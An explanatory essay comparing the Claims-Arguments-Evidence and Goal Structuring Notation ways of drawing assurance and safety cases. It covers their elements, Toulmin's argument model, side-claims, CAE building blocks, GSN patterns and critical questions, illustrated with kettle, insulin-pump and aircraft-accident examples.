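# Claims-Arguments-Evidence and Goal Structuring Notation: how the two ways of writing a safety argument differ

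## What an assurance case is and what the two notations contain

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a certain property in a certain setting. The property may be security or reliability; when it is safety, engineers call the argument a safety case. John Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, dates the practice to the British nuclear industry of the 1950s. Offshore oil operators adopted it after the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha platform, which killed 167 people, and the US Food and Drug Administration now asks makers of infusion pumps for a safety case. The reader is usually a regulator or an independent assessor who did not help build the system and must decide whether to believe the people who did.

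Most authors who draw the argument as a diagram use one of two notations. Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) comes from Adelard, a London consultancy, and Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) from the University of York.

The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), the rulebook for GSN, defines an assurance case as a compelling argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system, service or organisation will work as intended for a defined application in a defined environment. Adelard's definition, given by Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra in *The future of goal-based assurance cases*, differs slightly in describing the case as a documented body of evidence that provides the argument. Both definitions tie the claim to one application and one environment, which is what matters in practice. *The future of goal-based assurance cases* points out that nobody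 can call a bought-in component safe in isolation, because safety depends on where it is used. Its supplier can show at most that it "does what it says on the tin". The international standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026, also rests on claims supported by argumentation and evidence, according to its entry in the AI Standards Hub, an online catalogue of standards.

Suppose the maker of an electric kettle claims that the kettle will not overheat if someone switches it on empty. The maker supports this claim with two subclaims: the cut-out switch opens when the heating plate reaches 130 °C, and no current reaches the plate once the switch is open. The evidence is a report of a test in which a laboratory switched on 200 empty kettles and recorded the temperature at which each switch opened.

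A hurried reader of this argument in paragraph form could easily think that the laboratory had tested all of it. Drawing it as four boxes with lines between them makes the gaps easier to see. The line from the test report runs only to the first subclaim, and the second has nothing underneath it, so somebody has to find a wiring diagram or run another test. The step from the two subclaims to the claim is also open to question, because a hot plate can go on heating for a few seconds after the current stops. Both subclaims could be true of a kettle that still overheats, unless 130 °C leaves enough margin.

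Real cases are far bigger, and they were harder to read before people drew them as diagrams. Rushby quotes Wilson, Kelly and McDermid, who studied industrial safety cases in 1995 and found that they always had to annotate and cross-reference the text to extract the argument. The text often contained a convincing argument, but the reader had to find it. With a diagram, the author does that work instead. The diagram does not make the argument true, however. The Safety-Critical Systems Club states explicitly that GSN documents what the author asserts, and that the reader decides whether the support is good enough.

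### The elements and links

CAE grew out of Adelard's experience with real safety cases, particularly its assessment in the 1980s of the computer-based protection system for the Sizewell B nuclear power station. The firm described the method in a 1998 manual called ASCAD. GSN began at York in the early 1990s, in a project called ASAM-II, and Tim Kelly's doctoral thesis there did much to develop it. Adelard is also listed as a contributor to the GSN standard, and its software, ASCE, draws both notations.

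The GSN elements below come from Version 3 of the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) Standard*, which was issued in May 2021 and was still the latest version on the standard's page in May 2026. The CAE elements come from the firm Adelard's own short description, *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*, and from an annex drafted for version 2.4 of the *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel*, a common data format from the Object Management Group (OMG), a software standards body.

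| Purpose | GSN core (Version 3) | Basic CAE |
|---|---|---|
| A statement that is true or false | Goal (rectangle) | Claim |
| The reasoning from lower statements to a higher one | Strategy (parallelogram): describes how the supporting goals bear on the goal above | Argument: the rule or approach that leads to the claim above |
| Evidence | Solution (circle): a reference to an item of evidence | Evidence (rectangle): a reference to a report or other artefact |
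| Background | Context (rounded box): a reference or a short statement. Assumption (oval marked A): a statement the author deliberately leaves unsupported. Justification (oval marked J): a reason for a choice | "Other" (hexagon): explanations, constraints, context and comments that stand outside the logical argument |
| Links of support | SupportedBy (solid arrowhead): goal to goal, goal to strategy, goal to solution, strategy to goal | "Is subclaim of": claim to claim, claim to argument. "Supports": argument to claim. "Is evidence for": evidence to claim, evidence to argument |
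| Links to background | InContextOf (hollow arrowhead): goal or strategy to context, assumption or justification | OMG's annex defines none |

GSN arrows point down from a goal to whatever supports it, while CAE arrows point up from the support to the claim. Rushby thinks that arrow direction and box shape are the main differences between the notations themselves, but that the larger difference is in what their authors emphasize. CAE authors focus more on justifying each step, and GSN authors more on the overall structure. He also considers GSN's two types of arrowhead redundant, since the reader can already identify the kind of link from the shape of the box at the far end.

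GSN has no link from a strategy to a solution, so the kettle maker has to put the test report under a goal. In CAE, the evidence may attach to an argument node or to a claim. GSN also requires a goal to be a full statement with a subject and a verb, and a solution to be a noun phrase, because a solution is not a claim. "Cut-out test report" can therefore be a solution, but "The cut-out passed its test" is a claim and needs its own goal, with the report beneath it.

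GSN's core also includes a hollow diamond that an author puts under a goal or strategy to show that the argument stops there for now. The kettle maker would put one under the second subclaim.

### Toulmin's model

Both notations draw on the work of Stephen Toulmin, a British philosopher who argued in the 1950s that formal logic favors one kind of reasoning and neglects the kinds people use most. One of his examples, which Rushby reproduces, is roughly that almost no Swedes are Roman Catholics and Peterson is a Swede, so Peterson is almost certainly not a Roman Catholic. The premises give good reason for the conclusion without guaranteeing it. Toulmin wanted a way to lay out such arguments that showed the role of each part.

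Suppose the kettle maker argues directly from the tests that a kettle on a shop shelf will cut out in time. In Toulmin's terms, that conclusion is the *claim*. The *data*, which he also calls grounds, are that 200 kettles were tested and every one cut out in time. The *warrant* is the general rule that justifies moving from the data to the claim, here that kettles of one design from one factory behave alike. The *backing* is what supports the warrant, such as production records showing that every switch comes from one supplier and passes the same inspection. A *rebuttal* is a circumstance in which the warrant would not apply, such as the switch contacts having welded together with age. A *qualifier* is a word such as "presumably" or "almost certainly" that indicates how strongly the data support the claim. Dstl's *The Toulmin pattern*, a reference page from the British defence laboratory,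 describes how the parts connect: data, warrant and qualifier jointly support the claim, backing supports the warrant, and a rebuttal contradicts the claim.

This lets a reviewer judge the data separately from the warrant. The reviewer can accept every figure in the test report and still doubt that next year's kettles will resemble this year's. More figures of the same kind would not resolve that doubt.

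Bishop and colleagues describe how Toulmin's terms carry over to the notations. A CAE claim is Toulmin's claim, CAE evidence is his grounds, and the CAE argument node combines his warrant and backing. In GSN, a goal is a claim, and strategies and solutions relate to warrants and grounds. Rushby finds that assurance cases do not use Toulmin's qualifier, though he thinks any case that is not fully deductive should. None of GSN's six elements is specifically for rebuttals. The notations also allow long chains of steps, in which the claim of one step becomes the grounds of the next. Toulmin described single steps and did not foresee such chains, which Rushby credits to two later writers, Newman and Marshall.

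People in the field disagree about whether Toulmin's influence is good. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) treats safety arguments as mostly inductive, meaning that the evidence makes the conclusion probable without proving it, and holds that Toulmin's elements remain crucial to them. Rushby calls Toulmin's continuing influence unfortunate. Toulmin had in mind subjects like ethics and aesthetics, where people may not agree even on the premises. Rushby argues that doubt about a machine is doubt about facts, which is no reason to loosen the logic that connects them.

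The Safety-Critical Systems Club acknowledges that both Toulmin and goal-based requirements engineering, including a method called KAOS, heavily influenced GSN's early development. Requirements engineers work out what a system has to do before anyone builds it. In the goal-based version, they start from a broad aim and break it into narrower ones until each is small enough for some component or person to meet. This probably explains why GSN uses terms that are unusual for an argument, calling a conclusion a goal and a test report a solution. It also suggests a way of working, in which the author starts with what has to be shown and then looks for the means to show it.

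### Trees and graphs

Engineers sometimes describe a CAE argument as a tree and a GSN argument as a graph. Every box in a tree has exactly one parent, whereas a box in a graph can have several, so one test report can support two different claims.

The Safety-Critical Systems Club defines a GSN goal structure as a directed acyclic graph. The links have a direction, an element may have several parents and several children, and no chain of links may lead back to its starting point. This prevents a goal from supporting itself, even indirectly. A similar rule prevents a goal from providing its own context.

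CAE diagrams do not have to be trees. In his account of the notation, Rushby allows several argument steps to share the same subclaim or the same piece of evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell*, ask only for a connected "tree/graph". People mistakenly think CAE requires a tree because writing about it often refers to trees. Bishop and colleagues, for example, propose sorting a safety case into two "claim trees", one about the system and one about the quality of the case. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* presents claim trees as a simplified version of GSN. Many CAE diagrams are trees, as are many GSN diagrams.

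Using one box for shared evidence helps when that evidence changes. For example, the kettle maker might also use the 200-kettle test to support a claim that the casing stays cool enough to touch. If the laboratory later withdraws the report, a diagram with one shared box shows that both claims lose that support. If the author drew the report twice to keep the tree tidy, a reviewer may fix one copy and overlook the other, or mistake the two copies for two independent tests.

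### Three layers of CAE and three of GSN

CAE and GSN each come in versions of differing strictness. Basic CAE consists of the claim, argument, evidence and "other" nodes in the table. The CAE blocks, which Bloomfield and Netkachova (2014) derived in *Building Blocks for Assurance Cases* from an analysis of how real cases were built, limit each argument step to five kinds: decomposition, substitution, concretion, calculation and evidence incorporation. Assurance 2.0, the method that Bloomfield and Rushby summarise, is stricter still. It keeps the five blocks and asks that the subclaims of each step, with a side-claim where needed, logically guarantee the claim above. Where they do not, the author must flag the step as inductive. Assurance 2.0 also adds defeaters, which are recorded doubts, and a case is unfinished until each defeater has been answered or the author has accepted it as a residual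 risk.

CAE's requirements depend on whether an author uses the basic notation or Assurance 2.0. Adelard describes the argument node as optional when the reasoning is simple or well known to the audience, which is true of the basic notation. An author following Assurance 2.0 has to fit every step into one of the five blocks. Someone who compares GSN with "CAE" can therefore get opposite results depending on which of the two they use.

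For GSN, the layers are parts of one document. Part 1 of the standard is normative, meaning that it defines what counts as GSN. It contains the core and four extensions: reusable argument patterns, modules for splitting up a large argument, arguments about confidence, and a way to record challenges, which the standard calls dialectic. The extensions are as normative as the core, but an author can write good GSN without using them. Part 2, which the standard labels informative, gives guidance on how to build, word and review a goal structure. The Safety-Critical Systems Club notes that Part 1 does not prescribe good practice, so a diagram can follow every rule in it and still contain a bad argument.

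Confusing these parts leads to false contrasts. For example, people describe GSN as a top-down method because its well-known six steps work from the main goal to the evidence. Those steps are guidance, and the same guidance includes a procedure for working up from the evidence. The version of the standard also matters. The GSN standard had no notation for counter-arguments until Version 3 added provisions for dialectic arguments in 2021, so earlier complaints about this were correct. Rushby's 2015 account of GSN is based on the first version, from 2011.

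## How each notation represents a step of reasoning

To connect the two subclaims in the kettle argument to the claim above them, an author normally uses an argument node in CAE and a strategy in GSN. The two boxes sit in the same place and often contain similar words. In basic CAE, an argument node is nearly the same element as a GSN strategy, but the two differ in the CAE blocks and in Assurance 2.0.

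### Strategies and argument nodes

In GSN, the links between goals represent the inference. Suppose an author draws SupportedBy links directly from a goal G1 to goals G2 and G3. Under the normative rules of the Safety-Critical Systems Club, these links alone assert that the truth of G2 and G3 is sufficient to establish G1. The rules attribute the inference to the "indivisible combination" of the two links, so a reader should treat them together as a single inference.

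If the author then inserts a strategy between G1 and the other two goals, the assertion stays the same. The strategy is a brief description of the approach, such as "Argument by appeal to elimination of all hazards", and under the rules, adding one does not change the claims or the structure connecting them. A reviewer may find the description vague or misleading, but still has to accept or reject the inference from G2 and G3 to G1.

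Adelard defines the argument node of basic CAE in almost the same way, as a description of the approach that supports a claim. One of its examples, "argue by considering safety of subsystems", could go into a GSN strategy word for word. Another, "because wiring conforms to relevant electrical standards", fits less well because it is a reason and might be false. A GSN author would put it in a justification, or make it a goal and look for evidence that the wiring conforms. A basic CAE node can hold either kind of text, so the reader has to work out which it is.

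In the stricter forms of CAE, the argument node is a rule. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) describes arguments as reasoning rules that have to justify the claim from the evidence. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) goes further and requires an argument node between any two linked claims. The node, usually written in ordinary prose, has to justify the belief that the subclaims logically entail the claim above. Deleting it removes the reason for the step, whereas deleting a GSN strategy removes an explanation for the reader but leaves the argument unchanged.

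The justification can also point to material outside the diagram. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate this with an example from Michael Holloway of NASA, in which a father wants to know whether his son's friend Tim is a safe enough driver to take the son to a game. Holloway's argument is that Tim has met the legal requirements for driving, has not been in an accident, has a reputation for driving safely, and has nothing going on in his life that might make him drive worse than usual. The father could reasonably ask why the argument covers these four topics and whether they are enough. Answering him inside the diagram would require boxes for accident statistics and risk factors, which would soon crowd out the argument about Tim. Bloomfield and Rushby would instead have specialists write a separate "theory" of young men's driving safety, which the argument node would cite. The argument would then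 only have to show that the theory is credible and applies to Tim.

GSN authors can record much of the same content, but they spread it over several boxes. The strategy names the approach. Beside it, a justification can provide backing for the approach, and an assumption can state something that must be true for the supporting goals to be sufficient. Rushby observes that CAE authors usually put the justification inside the central node. The CAE blocks have a separate element, the side-claim, for the conditions on which a step depends, and no GSN element quite matches it.

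### Side-claims

A side-claim is an extra claim about why the subclaims are enough. The kettle argument needs one because the plate keeps heating after the switch opens at 130 °C. Suppose the plastic base softens at 160 °C, and "overheat" means that the plate reaches that temperature. The maker could add the side-claim that the plate gains no more than 20 °C after the current stops. The plate then cannot get hotter than 150 °C, so the subclaims are enough to show that it won't overheat. Without the side-claim, a reader has to trust that the maker considered the leftover heat.

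Bloomfield and Rushby give the general form of a step as follows:

side-claim implies (all the other subclaims together imply the parent claim)

This is logically equivalent to a simpler form:

(side-claim AND subclaim 1 AND … AND subclaim n) implies the parent claim

Both forms are false only when the side-claim and all the subclaims are true and the parent claim is false. Logically, the side-claim is therefore one more subclaim, as Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge. They keep it separate because its purpose is to ensure that the other subclaims make sense and together establish the parent claim.

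The longer form also suggests an order for reading the step, since the reader settles the side-claim first. In 2015 Rushby still used the older name "side-warrant" and treated it as essentially an assumption. He gives an example of why order can matter. The statement x/y > 3 makes no sense if y is zero, so a reader needs to know that y is not zero before considering it. He suggests reading each subclaim assuming that the earlier ones in the same step are true. If every subclaim could rely on every other, the reasoning might be circular.

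Authors often split a safety claim into one subclaim per hazard. The side-claim is that the author has found all the hazards and that the subclaims cover them singly and in combination. Combinations matter because an insulin pump that stays safe with a weak battery, and also with a poor sensor contact, may not stay safe with both at once. Work on the listed hazards cannot show that none are missing, so the evidence has to be about how the team searched for them. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest showing that the team used a well-accepted method of hazard analysis and applied it diligently.

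The GSN standard has almost the same condition in an example, where an assumption next to a strategy about eliminating hazards reads "All credible hazards have been identified". As an assumption, the condition is visible but needs no support, whereas a CAE side-claim needs support like any other claim. A GSN author who wants to support the condition can make it another goal beneath the strategy, but it then looks the same as the goals about individual hazards.

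CAE authors do not always write side-claims either. Bloomfield and colleagues say they often omit side-claims for brevity when outlining a case, although a real application would need them in full.

### When the parts add up to the whole

Rushby has an example of a system that must finish its work within 10 ms. It has three subsystems, which take at most 3 ms, 4 ms and 2 ms. These add up to 9 ms, so the system seems to meet its limit with room to spare. But something has to join the subsystems together, and that mechanism takes time as well. If m is the time it takes, the total T is

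T = t₁ + t₂ + t₃ + m

The three subclaims guarantee only that the total time T is at most 9 + m ms, where m is the time the joining mechanism takes, so the system is certain to meet its 10 ms limit only if m is at most 1 ms. With two handovers of 0.6 ms each, the total could reach 10.2 ms, and the claim would be false although all three subclaims were true. The side-claim therefore has to be that the joining mechanism takes no more than 1 ms and that each subsystem runs only once. If the second subsystem sometimes has to run twice, the subsystems alone could take 13 ms.

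An engineer can repair this step by measuring the handovers, because response times add up in a known way. Rushby contrasts it with an argument that an aircraft is safe because its wheels, rudder, wings and other parts are each safe. That argument has the same form, but measurement will not repair it, because a sound engine on a sound wing can make a dangerous aircraft if the engine is too heavy for that wing. The side-claim would have to be something like "an aircraft is safe whenever each of its parts is safe", and writing it down makes it obvious that it is false.

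Whether such an argument works depends on the property, the kind of system, and how the parts fit together. When the claim and subclaims concern the same property, Rushby generally requires that the property distribute over the parts, meaning that the whole has it if all the parts do. For example, an author might show that a software system has no runtime exceptions, which are errors that occur while a program is running, by showing that each component has none. The subclaims can also differ, as in the timing example, where each subsystem has its own limit.

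An argument for a property like safety usually has to cover the design that connects the components. Some architectures keep a fault in one component from spreading to the others. If the author can show that an architecture does this, the subclaims about the components can assume fairly benign surroundings. Bloomfield and colleagues also caution that some properties may not be relevant to a component at all. Their example is safety, which they treat as a property of the system.

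### Two strategies under one goal

A GSN author can put more than one strategy under the same goal. Suppose the kettle maker's goal is "The kettle is safe to use", and beneath it are two strategies, "Argument over electrical hazards" and "Argument over heat hazards", each with two goals of its own. Under the rules of the Safety-Critical Systems Club, both strategies are required, though a newcomer could easily take them for alternatives. The four lower goals together support the top goal in a single inference, and each strategy explains what its pair of goals contributes.

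Rushby objects that this is an abbreviation that leaves out a step. In full, the author would first split the top goal into two intermediate goals, "The kettle presents no electrical danger" and "The kettle presents no heat danger", and would give a strategy and a justification for that split. The short version gives neither the strategy nor the justification, so a reviewer has no obvious place to ask whether there are other kinds of danger, such as a sharp edge on the lid. Rushby would prefer authors to write such steps out, or at least to have a precise rule for interpreting the short version. Version 3 makes clear that both lines of argument are needed, but it still does not require the author to draw the intermediate goals.

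The rule is also awkward when an author has two lines of argument and believes that either would be enough. *Argument Schemes in Computer System Safety Engineering* (Yuan and Kelly, 2011) contains a GSN argument of this sort. The top goal is that a certain hazard cannot occur, and it is supported by a formal (mathematical) analysis and by extensive testing. Each is meant to support the claim individually, but the links mean only that the two together are sufficient. If somebody later finds a mistake in the analysis, the links do not show that the author considered the testing enough on its own, so the author has to state that in words.

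Core GSN has no link that means "either of these is enough". The pattern extension has a choice symbol, a solid diamond with a label such as "1 of 3", but it is for arguments that still have blanks to fill in, and authors normally settle the choice before they finish the argument. Assurance 2.0 has steps in which any one of the subclaims is enough. Bloomfield and Rushby consider these steps useful mainly in parts of a case meant to refute something.

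### The five CAE blocks

The definitions of the five blocks in this table follow Bloomfield and colleagues. The examples in the third column are Rushby's, except the last, which comes from Bloomfield and Rushby.

| Block | What the author does | Example | The kettle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | Splits a claim into parts | A claim about an aircraft system holds on the ground, in the air and in transition between them | The cut-out works when the kettle is empty, part-filled or full |
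| Substitution | Replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about an equivalent thing | A property of a model also holds for the real system | What is true of the 200 tested kettles is true of the kettles in shops |
| Concretion | Gives part of a claim a more precise definition | "Safe" becomes a claim about the probability of various kinds of loss | "Will not overheat" becomes "the plate stays below 160 °C" |
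| Calculation or proof | Computes or proves something from other claims | The average time to retrieve data follows from the times for two kinds of memory | 130 °C plus 20 °C is 150 °C |
| Evidence incorporation | Connects evidence to a claim that it directly supports | Tests reached a stated level of coverage | The report shows that all 200 switches opened at 130 °C or below |

Decomposition has the most varieties. Besides splitting a system into components, an author can split it by function, configuration, operating mode (such as takeoff, climb and cruise) or phase of life. An author can also split the property, for example by dividing security into confidentiality, integrity and availability. Rushby was surprised in 2015 that Adelard's list did not include hazards, since splitting by hazard is one of the most common ways to organise a safety argument. He guessed that Adelard counted hazards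 as part of the environment. In the later Assurance 2.0 work, he and Bloomfield treat splitting by hazard as an ordinary case of decomposition.

A safety argument can depend heavily on substitution, even though the step looks harmless. Medical device makers use it when they ask regulators in the United States to accept a new device because it is substantially equivalent to another. Engineers use it when they analyse a model and apply the result to the real system. In each case the side-claim is that the two things are similar enough in the ways that matter, and a reviewer who distrusts the argument should examine that claim first. The kettle maker's substitution depends on the factory still using the switch that the laboratory tested.

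Even a correct calculation also depends on conditions. Suppose a program finds 90 per cent of its data in a fast cache, in 2 nanoseconds, and fetches the rest from main memory in 100 nanoseconds. The average access time is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 100, or 11.8 nanoseconds. If the program finds only half of its data in the cache when customers use it, the average rises to 51 nanoseconds. The side-claim is that the 90 per cent figure holds in real use.

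Bloomfield and Rushby normally use two steps for evidence. The lower step is an evidence incorporation block, whose claim should be about "something measured" and so stay close to the evidence itself. A substitution block above it typically leads to a claim about "something useful". In their software example, the measured claim is that the team tested the program against its requirements and met a standard measure of how thoroughly tests exercise a program's decisions. The useful claim is that the program contains no unreachable code. With a single step, a reader could accept both the test report and the conclusion about the code without noticing that the conclusion needs a theory of testing to support it.

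An Assurance 2.0 case typically has concretion steps near the top, where the claims are vague. Substitution steps below them lead from abstract descriptions of the system to more detailed ones, and evidence comes at the bottom. The author can use decomposition or calculation at any level.

A GSN author can make any of these five kinds of step, but the strategy has the same shape each time, so only its text can show which kind it is. Rushby finds that GSN strategies typically behave like decomposition blocks, with text such as "Argument over each identified hazard". A reviewer who knows a block's type knows what to check. For a decomposition, the main concern is whether the list is complete, and for a substitution, whether the two things are equivalent.

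Bloomfield and Rushby argue that having only five types of block spares authors the "bewilderment of choice". *Tool Support for Assurance Case Building Blocks* (Netkachova, Netkachov and Bloomfield, 2015) presents software that helps authors assemble a case from the blocks. Bloomfield and Netkachova, who introduced the blocks, suggested only that they "might" make claims more precise. The blocks were derived from real cases, which is good evidence that engineers reason in these ways but weaker evidence that an author who has to use them will write a better case.

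### GSN patterns

A GSN pattern is a goal structure with blanks. The author puts placeholder text in curly brackets, as in "{System X} is acceptably safe", and marks the box as unfinished. A solid ball on a link means the author can repeat the part below it, and a hollow ball means the part is optional.

Yuan and Kelly borrow the example of a portable insulin pump from a software engineering textbook. A hazard analysis of the pump found eight hazards, including an insulin overdose, an exhausted battery and an infection. A pattern might have "{System X} is acceptably safe" at the top and a repeatable goal, "{Hazard} has been addressed", below. Filled in for the pump, it would have one top goal with eight goals beneath it, one for each hazard. Another manufacturer could fill in the same pattern for a pacemaker.

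The Safety-Critical Systems Club wants every pattern to have a written description as well as a diagram, and lists twelve topics that the description should cover. The topic closest to a side-claim is "applicability", which covers when others can use the pattern and what assumptions lie behind it. "Consequences" covers the work that remains after somebody has filled in the blanks. The rules for patterns generally require the user to fill in every blank before delivering the argument, but they do not require the user to copy the applicability conditions into it, so a reviewer who sees only the finished diagram may never learn what those conditions were.

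Some patterns are much larger than the one for the pump. Rushby describes five that together cover a complete software safety argument, including the hazards that each layer of development might introduce. One of them covers only whether the chosen strategy provides enough confidence. Rushby has reservations about the set and cannot tell how two of the patterns relate to each other, but he approves of the attempt to connect good development practice with the safety argument.

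Rushby worries that it is much harder to state the conditions for using a whole argument than for using a block. A block covers one step, so its side-claim can state those conditions accurately. The timing example needed a limit on the joining mechanism and a guarantee that each subsystem runs once. An argument with twenty steps may have twenty such sets of conditions, and whoever writes a pattern has to anticipate them for systems that nobody has designed yet. Rushby thinks software cases whose top claim is correctness may be an exception, because they are narrow enough for someone to write sound templates for whole arguments. For broader cases, he thinks sound use depends on human judgment, and he would welcome more guidance.

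This difference between blocks and patterns does not exactly match the difference between CAE and GSN, because CAE also has whole-argument templates. Adelard has published a set for weapons, munitions and explosives, and Rushby's worry applies to those too.

Bloomfield and Rushby have since proposed a way to reuse larger pieces of argument. They compare ordinary templates to macros in programming, which paste in a block of text that the programmer is then responsible for. An author who fills in an ordinary template likewise has to justify the result along with the rest of the case. Bloomfield and Rushby want templates to work more like subroutines, which a programmer can call without rewriting them. Experts would develop and check the template together with the theory behind it, and its side-claims would come with it. For example, a template might use the tools for CLEAR, Honeywell's notation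 for writing requirements, to argue that a system's requirements are correct. Its precondition would be that the requirements are written in CLEAR, and an author who cannot meet it would find out before doing the rest of the work. The side-claims put such conditions back into the argument, but someone still has to identify them.

### Argument schemes and critical questions

York had already produced some of the guidance Rushby wanted, and he cites it. Yuan and Kelly adapted argument schemes from informal logic, the study of how people argue in ordinary language. An argument scheme is a common form of argument, with premises and a conclusion, and a list of critical questions for testing it. In their introductory example, from the philosopher Douglas Walton, the conclusion is plausible because an expert asserts it. The critical questions include whether the person is an expert in the relevant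 field and whether other experts agree.

Yuan and Kelly propose ten schemes for the safety of computer systems:

| Scheme | Reasoning | Critical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard avoidance | The team has addressed all identified hazards, so the system is acceptably safe | Is the list complete? Is it accurate? Are the controls adequate? |
| Functional decomposition | Each safety-related function is safe and they do not interact dangerously, so the system is safe | Is the list of functions complete? |
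| Fault tree analysis | A diagram tracing a hazard to its root causes gives a probability, so that is the probability | Is the tree accurate? Are the causes independent? Are their probabilities right? Does history agree? |
| Historical data | An event has been rare, so it will be rare | Is the source credible? Do other sources agree? Does the number justify the rating? Is the past a guide to the future? Has the system changed? |
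| Formal verification | A mathematical check shows that the system meets its specification, so it does | Did the team perform the check properly? |
| Verification testing | Tests show that the system meets its specification, so it does | Were the tests rigorous? Did the team perform them properly? |
| Validation testing | Tests under operating conditions show that the system is safe, so it is | Do the conditions match real use? Are the results statistically significant? Did the team perform the tests properly? |
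| Diverse evidence | Several items of evidence each support the claim, so it is true | Are they independent? |
| Redundancy | The system has duplicate components, so it is reliable | Is their shared specification correct? Do their designs differ? |
| Development process | The team followed a standard process, so it did the work properly | Does the process fit the situation? Are the developers experienced? Was there time or cost pressure? |

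Yuan and Kelly test the scheme for historical data on a real accident. In 2006, leaking fuel caused a fire on an RAF Nimrod flying over Afghanistan, and all fourteen people on board died. The aircraft's safety case had listed this hazard but rated it "Improbable", because service records put the past rate of leaks between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁷. Yuan and Kelly match each of their critical questions to a criticism, several of them from the official inquiry. The database might not have captured all the minor leaks. Maintenance staff thought leaks were far more frequent than the figures suggested. The Nimrod had also been modified for in-flight refuelling, so the old records described a somewhat different aircraft.

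Yuan and Kelly think the accident might not have happened if somebody had asked these questions. That is possible, but they wrote the questions after the inquiry published its criticisms, so it is not surprising that the questions match the criticisms well. A harder test would be to give the questions to reviewers of a new case and see whether they find problems that other reviewers miss.

In 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus landed at Warsaw in a thunderstorm, and crosswinds tilted it so that it touched down on one wheel instead of two. A safety feature kept the brakes from working until both wheels were on the ground, so the brakes did not work for about nine seconds and the aircraft ran off the runway. Yuan and Kelly attribute this to a hazard that nobody had discovered, which is why their first question about hazard avoidance is how complete the list of hazards is. They also cite the loss of the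 Ariane 5 rocket, where the backup software was a copy of the main software and failed in exactly the same way. The question about differing designs should catch this problem.

Some critical questions are side-claims in a different form. "Is the list of hazards complete?" has the same content as the side-claim "The team has identified all hazards". But a side-claim is a box in the diagram, so the case has a visible gap until somebody supports that claim. A critical question is in a document that the reviewer may not consult, and the answer may never reach the diagram. A question has the advantage of allowing a partial answer. Yuan and Kelly ask "how complete" the list is, and a reviewer might reply that it is very good for electrical hazards and weak for infections, which is more useful than a plain yes or no.

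In functional decomposition, Yuan and Kelly include the absence of hazardous interactions between the functions as a premise. The example is an engine controller that manages fuel, controls the thrust reverser and communicates with the airframe. A CAE author would put this kind of condition in a side-claim, but the formula for a block shows that making it a premise instead makes no logical difference.

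The schemes only partly address Rushby's worry about large patterns. Most of them cover a single step, as blocks do, so they show how to state conditions for each step of a pattern but not the conditions under which the whole pattern fits a new system. They improve on the blocks by being more specific. In CAE, a fault tree would come under the calculation block, whose definition does not prompt anyone to ask whether the root causes are independent. Yuan and Kelly's scheme does. Two causes that each have a probability of one in a thousand have a one-in-a-million chance of occurring together if they are independent, but that chance can be as high as one in a thousand if they share a cause.

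The testing example shows how large the gap between premise and conclusion can be, even in a very ordinary argument. The premise is that the insulin pump never exceeded its maximum dose in 400 tests, and the conclusion is that it never will. If the tests were a random sample of real use and the pump exceeded the dose once in every 134 deliveries on average, it would still have about a one in twenty chance of passing all 400. The critical question about how rigorous the testing was reasonably prompts a reviewer to look into this, but the reviewer has to know enough statistics to do so. A CAE author who separated the measured claim, "The pump did not exceed the maximum dose in 400 tests", from the useful one, "The pump will not exceed the maximum dose", would face the same gap and have to write a justification for crossing it.

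Asking these questions also takes skilled people. In *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues (2016) turn to software for help because experts review safety arguments by hand and their expertise is expensive. Bloomfield and Rushby have a similar plan for CAE. Because an Assurance 2.0 argument contains only five types of block, they think it is feasible to list the likely objections to each type and have a tool show them to the author during writing.

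## Whether each step should be a proof

An author adds a side-claim to close the gap between the subclaims and the claim above them. People who study assurance cases disagree about whether the author always has to close it.

A step is deductive if the claim must be true when the subclaims are true, and inductive if true subclaims only make the claim likely. In the kettle argument, the step to "the kettle will not overheat" is deductive once it includes the side-claim about leftover heat. The step from 200 tested kettles to next year's kettles is inductive, because the factory might change something.

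New information also affects the two types of step differently. If a reader of Toulmin's example learns that Peterson the Swede sings in a Catholic choir, both premises are still true, but the conclusion that he is not a Roman Catholic is now doubtful. This cannot happen with a deductive step, because anyone who doubts its conclusion has to reject a premise.

In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) argue that steps should be "as deductive as possible and inductive only as strictly necessary". The opposing view, which goes back to Toulmin and has supporters at York, is that safety arguments are inductive by nature. The two sides disagree about where in the case the uncertainty belongs. Neither thinks anyone can prove a machine safe, and Rushby himself calls an assurance case as a whole inductive.

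### Validity and soundness

An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, whatever the words in them mean. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are also true. Rushby illustrates the difference with variations on an old example:

- All men are mortal, and Socrates is a man, so Socrates is dead. This is invalid, because the premises say nothing about whether he has died yet.
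- All men are blue-eyed, and Socrates is a man, so Socrates is blue-eyed. This is valid but unsound, because the general rule is false.
- All men are mortal, and Spiderman is a man, so Spiderman is mortal. This is also valid but unsound, because the statement about Spiderman is false.

In an assurance case, a false general rule corresponds to a bad reasoning step, and a false statement about Spiderman corresponds to bad evidence. Software can detect the mistake about Socrates being dead, but not the other two, because spotting them requires knowing about eyes and Spiderman.

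Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, apply both tests. Validity is easy to check because their arguments have a simple form. Their software checks that all the boxes connect, that there is one top claim, and that every branch ends in evidence or a stated assumption. It does not check what the claims mean. An argument that a kettle is safe because it is red would therefore pass if it included a photograph of the kettle as evidence. The step from "red" to "safe" is treated as a premise, and a person has to notice that it is false. Nearly all the work of judging a case is therefore judging its soundness.

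### The case for deductive steps

Bloomfield and Rushby call their approach Natural Language Deductivism. The author writes the argument in ordinary language, and the reader treats it as a proof whose premises are plausible rather than certain. The name began as an insult from critics who thought the approach described informal argument poorly. Bloomfield and Rushby agree that it does not describe informal argument in general, but they consider it right for assurance cases and say they use the name "with pride".

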